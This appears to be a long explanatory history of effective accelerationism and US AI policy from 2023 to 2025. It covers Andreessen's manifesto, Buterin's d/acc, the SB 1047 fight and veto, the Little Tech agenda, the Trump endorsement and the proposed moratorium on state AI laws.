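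Andreessen writes that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths which a prevented AI could have averted are "a form of murder". The first claim deserves to be taken seriously, because if an AI system could find a treatment that saves 1,000 people a month, a three-month delay would lead to 3,000 deaths, and nobody would know who the victims were. But he leaves out the deaths a delay could prevent. If testing during those three months exposed a fault that would have killed 10,000 people, releasing the system immediately would have caused more deaths than waiting. Drug regulators routinely weigh the harm of delay against the harm of early release, and being too cautious does not make them murderers.

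The word also makes political compromise harder. Legislators who want a testing requirement may be open to shortening it from three months to one, but they are less likely to negotiate with someone who has told them that any delay is a killing.

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He then describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" conducted under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He adds that people who hold such ideas suffer from resentment and need help to escape it. The list groups AI safety advocates with environmentalists, academic critics of AI and the compliance departments of ordinary companies. Few of these people had much in common before, and some had no quarrel with AI.

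His history is also shaky. He says the precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete, was invented to stop nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution.

The manifesto clearly draws on Verdon. It closes with a list of "patron saints" that begins with "@BasedBeffJezos" and "@bayeslord" and also includes Nick Land. Andreessen keeps Land's "techno-capital machine" and the pairing of intelligence with energy, but leaves out the thermodynamic argument and the will of the universe. He writes instead about wages, falling prices, nuclear power stations and the military strength of "America and her allies", which are all familiar subjects to members of Congress.

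Andreessen also drops the indifference to whether humans or machines inherit the future. He wants 50 billion people or more, and writes of the techno-capital machine, "It serves us." This position is far easier to defend in public, but he gives no argument for it, whereas Verdon at least explained why competition might leave unmodified humans behind. Andreessen does not address Verdon's worry that one company could pull far ahead in AI, since he holds that markets prevent monopolies.

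Some readers who shared Andreessen's enthusiasm had reservations. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith welcomed an "uncompromising blast" after the gloomy 2010s, then restated techno-optimism in his own terms. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, was much more critical. Fortune (2023) quoted his warning that treating so much of society with "withering contempt" would turn people against growth. Klein is a leading advocate of building more housing and clean energy, and so was a potential ally. His reaction is therefore better evidence that the language hurt the cause than a lifelong opponent's complaint would be. Andreessen's firm has shown no regret, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation about the essay.

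### The OpenAI crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes how the press presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow the development of AGI, and accelerationists, who wanted to speed it up. This account suited the movement because it seemed to show that a few unelected people worried about AI could wreck the field's most successful company, and it made Altman's return look like a victory for the accelerationists.

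The story had some basis, because members of the board had ties to effective altruism and the company's non-profit structure existed to put safety ahead of profit. But Altman was not a typical accelerationist. He had joked to Beff Jezos online that "you cannot out-accelerate me", yet he had also signed the extinction warning and asked senators to introduce licensing. His company kept its best models closed, which the "Keep AI Open" crowd had gathered to oppose a few hours after an OpenAI event nearby. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about safety or the pace of development.

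Molly White objected in Citation Needed that the two-sided story also left out everyone who was neither an effective altruist nor an accelerationist, including researchers who study the harm AI does now. She noted that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to reach a mainstream audience after the crisis. The movement therefore gained publicity from a dispute it had not started and that was probably about something else.

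### Verdon's name and Raimondo's warning

On 1 December, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, Baker-White (2023) matched details that Jezos had let slip to public facts about Verdon. A forensic specialist then compared recordings of the two and found that the speaker was almost three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon confirmed his identity in an interview and said that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". According to Studio Dirt, he also told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his online intensity was what the algorithms amplified. These remarks lend some support to his 2026 claim that Jezos had been a character.

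Forbes justified identifying Jezos by citing his growing influence. Many in the technology industry were furious, and Pirate Wires (2023), a pro-technology publication, accused the magazine of exposing Verdon against his wishes and interviewing him "under extreme emotional duress". Pseudonyms had let the founders speak without trouble at work, and Verdon had broken no law. But he also ran the chip company Extropic, and until December his readers could not know that he stood to profit from the fastest possible growth of AI, which he was urging. Roose thought the article removed some of the movement's mystique but did not dampen its followers' enthusiasm.

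A day later, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California. Martin (2023) reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* that she asked for more money to enforce export controls on advanced chips. She also criticised a view in Silicon Valley that she summed up as "this 'move fast and break things,' effective acceleration". "We can't embrace that with AI," she said, "it's too dangerous." "Move fast and break things" was an old Facebook motto, and Raimondo treated it and e/acc as the same attitude. Her remarks are quoted in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, an opinion article by a software engineer who thought her hostile to American companies.

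Raimondo was an early case of a senior policymaker using the movement's language to reject it. Her opinion mattered because Biden's executive order on AI had just given her department an important role. There is little reason to think e/acc's slogans changed American policy, since the order came first and she would probably have favoured caution anyway. But she could use the name as a convenient shorthand for recklessness, which is roughly what Grimes had warned the founders about nine months earlier. That shorthand also obscured some common ground, because Raimondo and Andreessen both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

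According to Roose, adherents took such warnings from Washington as a sure sign "that they had trolled the right people". A rebuke from a cabinet secretary brings attention and new followers on social media, but it is less useful to anyone who will later need help from that secretary's department.

### Buterin's alternative: d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, liked much of what e/acc stood for. In a long essay of 27 November 2023, he agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, and blamed regulators for holding up covid tests and malaria vaccines. But he thought speed was not enough. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and doubted that the pursuit of profit alone would have achieved this. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it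 is a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and might even exterminate them.

Buterin's alternative was the first rival to e/acc, and he called it "d/acc", in the style of the movement's own name. The "d" has several meanings, and in a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), he spelled the idea out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others, an idea he took from effective altruists, e/acc's chief adversary, who call it differential technology development.

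The proposal depends on the balance between attack and defence, since some inventions make it easier to harm people and others make it easier to protect them. When attacks are easy, frightened citizens accept surveillance, censorship or compulsory health measures, which give power to the people who administer them. Better protection reduces the demand for such measures. Buterin's model is Switzerland, whose mountains made invasion difficult and so helped it remain free and decentralised. Engineers can build technology that offers similar protection elsewhere.

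He looked for them in four areas. In the physical world he wanted infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and defences against disease. In computing, where everyone can agree who the attacker is, as when a password is stolen, he favoured better security and cryptography. This included zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen. Where people can't agree who the attacker is, as with misinformation, he praised Community Notes, a system on X that attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful.

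Under his plan for pandemics, automatic monitoring would detect an outbreak, cleaner indoor air would slow its spread, and within a month people would be giving themselves an open-source vaccine by nasal spray. A government with these tools would have less reason to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. The defences would work whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI model, so they are worth having even if fears about AI are exaggerated.

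Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is a harder problem for d/acc. Some safety advocates had proposed that a single international body develop it. Buterin ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. Respondents preferred delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but they preferred delay whether the group was a corporation, a government or an international body.

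Buterin was no more confident in the accelerationists' preferred answer, a world of many AIs that keep each other in check. Ethereum had tried to preserve a similar balance among the programs that run its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people campaigned to reduce it. If one AI could improve itself rapidly, there might be no time for such a campaign. Buterin hoped to keep humans involved at every step of an AI's decisions, then to link brains to computers, and perhaps eventually to upload minds. This is the most speculative part of his essay, and its vision is surprisingly close to Verdon's.

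The two men also shared a fear of concentrated power. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quoted Buterin's complaint about "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group opaque power. One of his examples was OpenAI's board, which he said had made a momentous decision in secret and refused to explain it. Verdon had told Forbes that AI must not end up "in the hands of a single company". But Verdon expects competition to select good technologies, while Buterin wants people to choose them and would accept some government intervention if persuasion failed. Buterin was also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, which seemed to him to depend on trusting the United States to be on the right side of most future wars.

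### How accelerationists could answer

Readers in both camps called the essay reasonable. The people Buterin thanked for comments included Sriram Krishnan, then at Andreessen Horowitz, and Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of human extinction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how the essay combined ideas "often thought to be in tension". Buterin had made it easy for accelerationists to agree by describing d/acc as a more selective "subspecies of e/acc".

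The founders' doctrine gives them reason to resist this selectivity. Verdon and bayeslord had already argued that nobody can predict a complex economy well enough to pick its winners, and the same would apply to sorting inventions into defensive and offensive ones. A machine that assembles DNA for a vaccine can also assemble it for a virus. Buterin conceded that the boundary is blurred, but he thought the distinction was still useful, just as the idea of freedom is useful despite disputes over taxation. His case is strongest for spending. A foundation that pays for air filters does not have to classify every technology, and if it chooses badly it wastes its own money, whereas a government that bans an invention as offensive needs to be right much more often.

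Andreessen's manifesto suggests a different reply, that more technology will solve whatever problems technology creates. On this view, defences will appear because people will pay for them. This sometimes happens, as with antivirus software. But when a school buys air filters, much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them, such as pupils' grandparents and strangers on the bus, so schools will buy too few. A market can underproduce this sort of defence for decades, however fast technology advances.

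People worried about extinction also found a gap in Buterin's argument. Smog and the thinning ozone layer did damage for years while governments worked out how to respond, but one reader asked what would happen if the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI were also the last. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction warning in May, summarised Buterin as preferring defensive technology to government control of AI. That approach gave scientists and donors plenty to work on, but it gave legislators little guidance on what to require of the largest AI companies before they release a model.

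Buterin disagrees with e/acc about aims, whereas the later dispute over whether to accept safety rules in exchange for preemption was about tactics. Someone who accepts that exchange may see the rules only as a concession, but a supporter of d/acc would want some of the same protections even if no opponent had asked for them.

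## 2024: The first lobby group and the fight over California's SB 1047

Alliance for the Future, a lobby group for effective accelerationism, opened in Washington in early 2024. Guillaume Verdon sat on its board, and its director was Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer who wrote a newsletter about AI. The group was a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may lobby without limit and does not have to name its donors publicly.

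In its launch manifesto, Alliance for the Future promised to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Its main principle was that the law should ban harmful acts rather than regulate the technology. The group argued that courts punish people who commit fraud by email, not the people who invented email. It rejected new agencies and licensing schemes, wanted more funding for open-source developers, and asked lawmakers to stop officials from turning existing laws against "heterodox" AI companies.

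The principle works well for fraud, because the police can catch the culprit and a court can compensate the victim. It is weaker against a disaster that kills thousands of people, since no punishment can undo it. For the same reason, governments inspect aircraft designs before airlines carry passengers. The Alliance's counterexample was nuclear power, which it thought the United States had regulated almost out of existence.

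The manifesto also broke with e/acc's founding doctrine. Verdon and his co-founders had written in 2022 that nothing could stop technocapitalism, but the manifesto quoted the investor Peter Thiel's warning against believing that technology has "a momentum or will of its own".

Chau kept his distance from the e/acc label. He told an interviewer at the launch that the movement held positions on the meaning of life, while the Alliance was a practical organisation with a narrower purpose. He also said he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that targeted criminals with negligible burden on ordinary users. His position left some room for negotiation, but the manifesto's descriptions of opponents as "techno-nihilists" who might "strangle AI in its crib" reduced it.

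Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* soon reported that Chau had repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country", described single women as "leftover" and falsely claimed that George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020, was a domestic abuser. Some of these remarks came in posts about AI policy. Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The Alliance's *About Us* page later listed him among its alumni as a former executive director, with no date or reason for his departure. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, became chairman, and Verdon stayed on the board beside Jon Askonas, a professor of politics. The group also took on Neil Siefring, a former senior staffer in the House of Representatives.

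It is hard to find anything the Alliance changed. Chau got his views into Politico and won an endorsement from Adam Thierer, an established think-tank scholar, though Transformer did not suggest that either knew of his remarks. Larger organisations were already making the same case in Washington, where IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch had joined a loose campaign against strict AI rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, and by spring 2024 he was saying that his colleagues had become more sceptical about extreme dangers.

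No lawmaker is on record as refusing to meet the Alliance because of Chau or Verdon. Their reputations would have been a greater handicap in California, where Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship and the year's most important AI bill was advancing.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, five months after publishing an outline and asking for comments. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions on which someone had spent at least $10 million, and it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had yet reached 10²⁶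 operations.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan, test a model before release and take "reasonable care" to prevent it from causing severe harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that developers would also have had to undergo an annual outside audit and report safety incidents. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and required the owners of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Developers would not have needed a licence or the state's permission to release a model.

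The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, credited the progressives with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics, which the bill included alongside its safety rules.

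Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited scientists in the field, endorsed the bill. Neither the tech right nor the start-ups were united against it. Elon Musk, by then a supporter of Trump, also endorsed it, and SafeSecureAI, the supporters' website, published letters in favour from the software company Notion and the AI start-up Imbue.

### Who opposed it, and why

The bill's accelerationist opponents were the Alliance, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Garry Tan's Y Combinator. Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, which offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. The firm warned on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. It also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, the journalist Garrison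 Lovely and Transformer reported in *Lies and deception*.

Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected for different reasons. She told Wiener that she firmly supported AI regulation and liked the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute. But she thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties, because developers did not yet have a standard test for whether a model might cause a catastrophe. She also complained that the bill neglected harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes. That argument invited laws against those harms, which an accelerationist would not have wanted.

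Open-source developers worried about control, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, while one that sells access on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses the model. Lofgren feared that if the original developer could be held responsible for what strangers did with a model, large companies would stop publishing theirs, which would hurt the small firms and universities that relied on them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument in Fortune. She did not mention there that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, a conflict of interest readers should have known about, though it does not make her argument wrong.

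Trade associations had more ordinary complaints. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, pointed out that developers would have to report "unsafe behavior" by a model although the bill did not define "unsafe". OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, opposed the bill, arguing in part that AI safety was a federal matter.

The fear that large AI companies might use safety rules to shut out competitors also helped bring unlikely groups together. In May 2024, Mehlman and Perault (2024) noted in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* that Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, a leading critic of corporate monopolies, had both raised this concern in submissions to the British Parliament. Perault now heads Andreessen Horowitz's AI policy work, so he has an interest in presenting opposition to regulation as broad, but the two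 submissions do agree on this point. However, the institute wants the government to restrain large companies, while Andreessen Horowitz mostly wants it to leave small ones alone.

### The claim about prison

Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups which said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Alliance went further, telling supporters that a new Frontier Model Division with "police powers" could jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". In fact, the division's duties were administrative. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they included reviewing the certificates that developers would submit each year.

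The jail claim had a small basis in the text. Early drafts required developers to sign those certificates under penalty of perjury, and the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that this expanded the scope of the crime. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out. But perjury means knowingly swearing to a false statement. A developer could have committed it by swearing that a model had passed a test it had failed, but not by honestly certifying test results that later turned out to be wrong.

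Wiener made this point on 1 July in an open letter to both firms, SafeSecureAI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and called the jail claim a "scare tactic". Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied a month later with a better argument in a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He argued that the certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause, but there was no agreed way to estimate them. Executives might fear that a prosecutor would treat an honest omission as a lie, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless to the state.

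This was a fair criticism of the drafting, and an amendment could address it. In mid-August Wiener removed the criminal penalties, leaving only civil ones, and dropped the Frontier Model Division.

### The claims about start-ups and open-source models

Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would burden start-ups, while Wiener said it would not affect them. Both overstated their case. Ramaswamy's letter mentioned several start-ups that had raised well over $100 million to train models, so the bill could in principle have covered a young company. But a company that can spend that much on one model can also afford a lawyer and an auditor.

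The firm had a stronger point about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The draft it was responding to covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, whatever the cost. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million, which few small firms could have paid in 2024. But if computing became ten times cheaper, the bill would have covered a $3 million project. The final version solved this problem by setting a $10 million minimum cost.

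The firm also falsely claimed that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" serve dangerous purposes. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty, and the final bill required only reasonable care.

The argument over the so-called kill switch was less clear-cut. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, and opponents said this would amount to a ban on open-source AI because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the requirement had always applied only to models in the developer's possession, and that he had amended the text to make this clear. Ramaswamy maintained that the amended wording set this limit only for modified versions, not for the original model. By the time the bill reached the governor, it covered only models that companies "directly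 control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Liability for open-weight models was a more serious concern, and changing the shutdown clause did not remove it.

### The claim that AI was no longer a "black box"

Andreessen Horowitz had made its least defensible claim before Wiener introduced the bill. Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Engineers do not write the rules it follows, and people who look at the numbers usually cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers call such a system a black box, and safety advocates cite this as a reason for testing and oversight.

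In late 2023 the firm told President Biden, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved this issue". Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated the claim to a bipartisan US Senate forum that December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he said that the industry had "now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models", and presented this as a reason why open-source AI did not need heavy regulation.

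Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes him and reports that Casado later conceded under questioning that the statement was untrue. It also reports that the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said he had not proofread it and called the passage "clearly incorrect".

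Three years of progress have not made the claim true. In late 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers still wrote of AI models, in their *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The outlook has improved since then. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. But researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing why a model made a decision, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and towards work such as catching misbehaviour as it happens.

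Casado's mistake also undermined his argument for open-source AI. He told senators that thousands of people can check open-source software for flaws. That works because programmers can read ordinary code. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model freely, which is a benefit, but they cannot find flaws by reading the weights line by line.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", which was close to Lofgren's complaint. He did not mention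 prison, China or open-source models.

This reasoning was not accelerationist, and following it could have left start-ups worse off. A law that also covered small models in sensitive uses would have reached many of the companies Andreessen Horowitz said it was protecting. Newsom disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", said that California might have to act without Congress, and noted that he had signed over a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month. In a statement issued through the California Senate, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

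The reasons Newsom gave in his veto message may not be the ones that mattered most. He began it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had reason to keep them happy. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and one of the most influential Democrats in the state, had also publicly opposed the bill.

The accelerationists may have helped bring this about indirectly. Lovely and Transformer trace how claims moved from Andreessen Horowitz to more trusted people. Li repeated the kill-switch argument, Pelosi cited Li and a group of House Democrats that included Lofgren, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. A Democratic governor could side with Pelosi and Li, a Stanford professor, much more easily than with Beff Jezos. But the sequence does not prove that the firm persuaded Li or Lofgren, who could have reached their own conclusions.

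The campaign's tone bothered Wiener, who told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." He had contacted Y Combinator in 2023, before he drafted the bill, and in July 2024 he was still waiting for detailed proposals from either firm. Even so, he changed several provisions that his critics had attacked. The AI company Anthropic was more cooperative. It asked for specific amendments in July, got many of them, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

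Andreessen Horowitz kept fighting SB 1047 after it was amended and got the veto it wanted from Governor Gavin Newsom. Confrontation achieved more for accelerationists here than compromise could have, because one sympathetic governor was enough to stop the bill. The victory was temporary, though, as Newsom signed a narrower safety bill by Wiener the following year.

### The "Little Tech" agenda

On 5 July 2024, four days after Wiener's open letter, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published a broader political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). "Little Tech" was their name for start-ups, as opposed to giants such as Google. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and argued that large companies use regulation to keep new competitors out. They wanted more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration, more military contracts for new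 firms and looser rules in health care, education and housing.

The name was politically useful because it presented the programme as a defence of small companies against big ones, which many Democrats and populists would like to support. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* had instead asked readers to side with technology against its critics. But the interests of investors and small companies are not always the same. Andreessen had long sat on the board of Meta, and one of the founders' complaints was that regulators were stopping large companies from buying start-ups. Such sales make the large companies larger, and they are also one of the main ways venture capitalists get their money back.

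Andreessen and Horowitz also told politicians that they would support anyone who supported Little Tech, oppose anyone who opposed it, and work "in good faith" with those in between, regardless of party or positions on other issues. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) put the firm's recent contributions to political committees at nearly $50 million, most of it to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake had spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat, in a primary election.

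### The endorsement of Trump

On 16 July the two founders endorsed Donald Trump for president. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast, compared the candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. They objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would have taxed investors on the rise in value of their shares before they sold them. They also welcomed the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

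Horowitz argued that governments should regulate problems as they appear. He compared acting on fears of future AI to banning cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles per hour. Waiting for problems to appear works when dangers grow slowly, but even Newsom agreed, when he vetoed SB 1047 that September, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

The founders also spent much of the podcast discussing which officials would meet them. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes their complaint that they had tried and failed to see Biden, and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump had dinner with them for three hours at his golf club. Techdirt concludes that the endorsement was always about access and never about policy. That is too strong, because cryptocurrency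 enforcement and the proposed tax threatened the firm's business directly. But the two motives are hard to separate, since investors who want to change policy need officials to listen to them.

The founders had some access to senior officials but did not win their agreement. They said they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Raimondo had condemned "effective acceleration" in a speech in December 2023. If she met the founders after that speech, her dislike of the slogan did not stop her from seeing investors who had embraced it.

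Trump offered the investors a better deal. They could supply money for his campaign and, for a new administration, people who understood chips, data centres and AI models, whom political parties rarely employ. In return they hoped for repeal of the AI order, friendlier regulators and a say in who got the jobs. None of this required an explicit exchange, which would have been illegal, because a candidate could adopt positions the donors liked and they could support him for holding them.

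It is not clear how much the investors changed Trump's mind. Techdirt suggests that he rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but he had already promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order. According to Horowitz, Trump told them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China to it. He agreed with them about speed but did not share their confidence that the technology was safe. In October Horowitz told his staff that he would also donate to groups supporting Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, whom he described as a friend.

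## January 2025 to summer 2026: In government, and the campaign against state AI laws

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had welcomed Trump's promise to repeal it when they endorsed him, so accelerationists got one of their main requests before most of their allies had started work in the White House. On 23 January, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI.

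### Allies in office

David Sacks advised the president as a "special government employee", a status that limits work to 130 days a year and allowed him to stay at his investment firm. Sriram Krishnan, who had recently left Andreessen Horowitz, became senior policy adviser on AI. Neither needed the Senate's approval. They could draft orders for the president and tell agencies what he wanted, but they had no votes in Congress. Before Krishnan started work, right-wing activists who supported Trump attacked his appointment because he favoured more skilled immigration.

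Vice President JD Vance announced the new policy to other governments at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told them. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised them to be suspicious whenever a dominant company asks for safety rules, which was nearly the same as the "Little Tech" argument. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

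Trump's advisers published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It framed AI as a matter of national competitiveness, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Accelerationists had wanted most of its ninety or so recommendations for years, including faster permits for data centres and power stations, encouragement for open-weight models and a review of federal rules that slow AI down.

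The plan also contained more about safety than Vance's speech had suggested. It recommended that the government test frontier models for national-security dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The testing would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been Biden's AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June. The plan called for research into how models work and how to control them, better preparation for AI accidents, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. It described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood", although Andreessen Horowitz had told the previous administration that the industry had solved this problem.

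Few of these measures would have imposed legal duties on AI companies, so an accelerationist could accept nearly all of them and still oppose regulation. But officials who agreed with much of the movement's programme had now said in writing that some of the dangers were real, which made it harder to dismiss state legislators who said the same.

The plan was cautious about state laws. It advised agencies to withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but said Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected a much bolder proposal.

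### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax cuts and spending. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) sets out the text, which would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The moratorium would have suspended existing laws as well as blocking new ones. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the drafters exempted laws with criminal penalties before the House voted. It was unclear whether a state could punish a company after the moratorium ended for something it had done while the moratorium was in force.

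The definitions made the ban very broad. An "automated decision system" was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That covers frontier models, but also software that advises landlords on rents or ranks job applicants. Stanford researchers found that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016 (cited in The Markup, 2025). California had 20 laws at stake and 30 more proposals before its legislature.

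The bill offered no federal rules in place of the state ones. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had helped lead the House AI task force, argued that entrepreneurs could not cope with fifty sets of rules. He hoped Congress would pass a national framework and that the moratorium would not have to last the full ten years. But the moratorium would have reduced the pressure on Congress to write that framework. Companies facing strict state laws have a reason to seek a federal compromise, and they would have lost most of that reason once the states could no longer enforce those laws.

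The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, and it would have failed if Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted no. She discovered the moratorium, on pages 278 and 279 of the bill, only after voting for it, according to Insurance Journal's *Tax Bill’s Bid to Ban New AI Rules Faces Bipartisan Blowback* (2025). She wrote on X that nobody could know what AI would be able to do within a decade, and promised to vote against the package if it came back with the clause intact.

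### Why the ban came with broadband money

Republicans used the budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. They held 53 seats, and an ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are not mainly about the budget from a reconciliation bill, and a ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. Obernolte had tried to meet this objection by calling the moratorium a "necessary term and condition" of a $500 million programme to modernise federal computers.

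Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on grants. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop regulating AI for ten years. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version.

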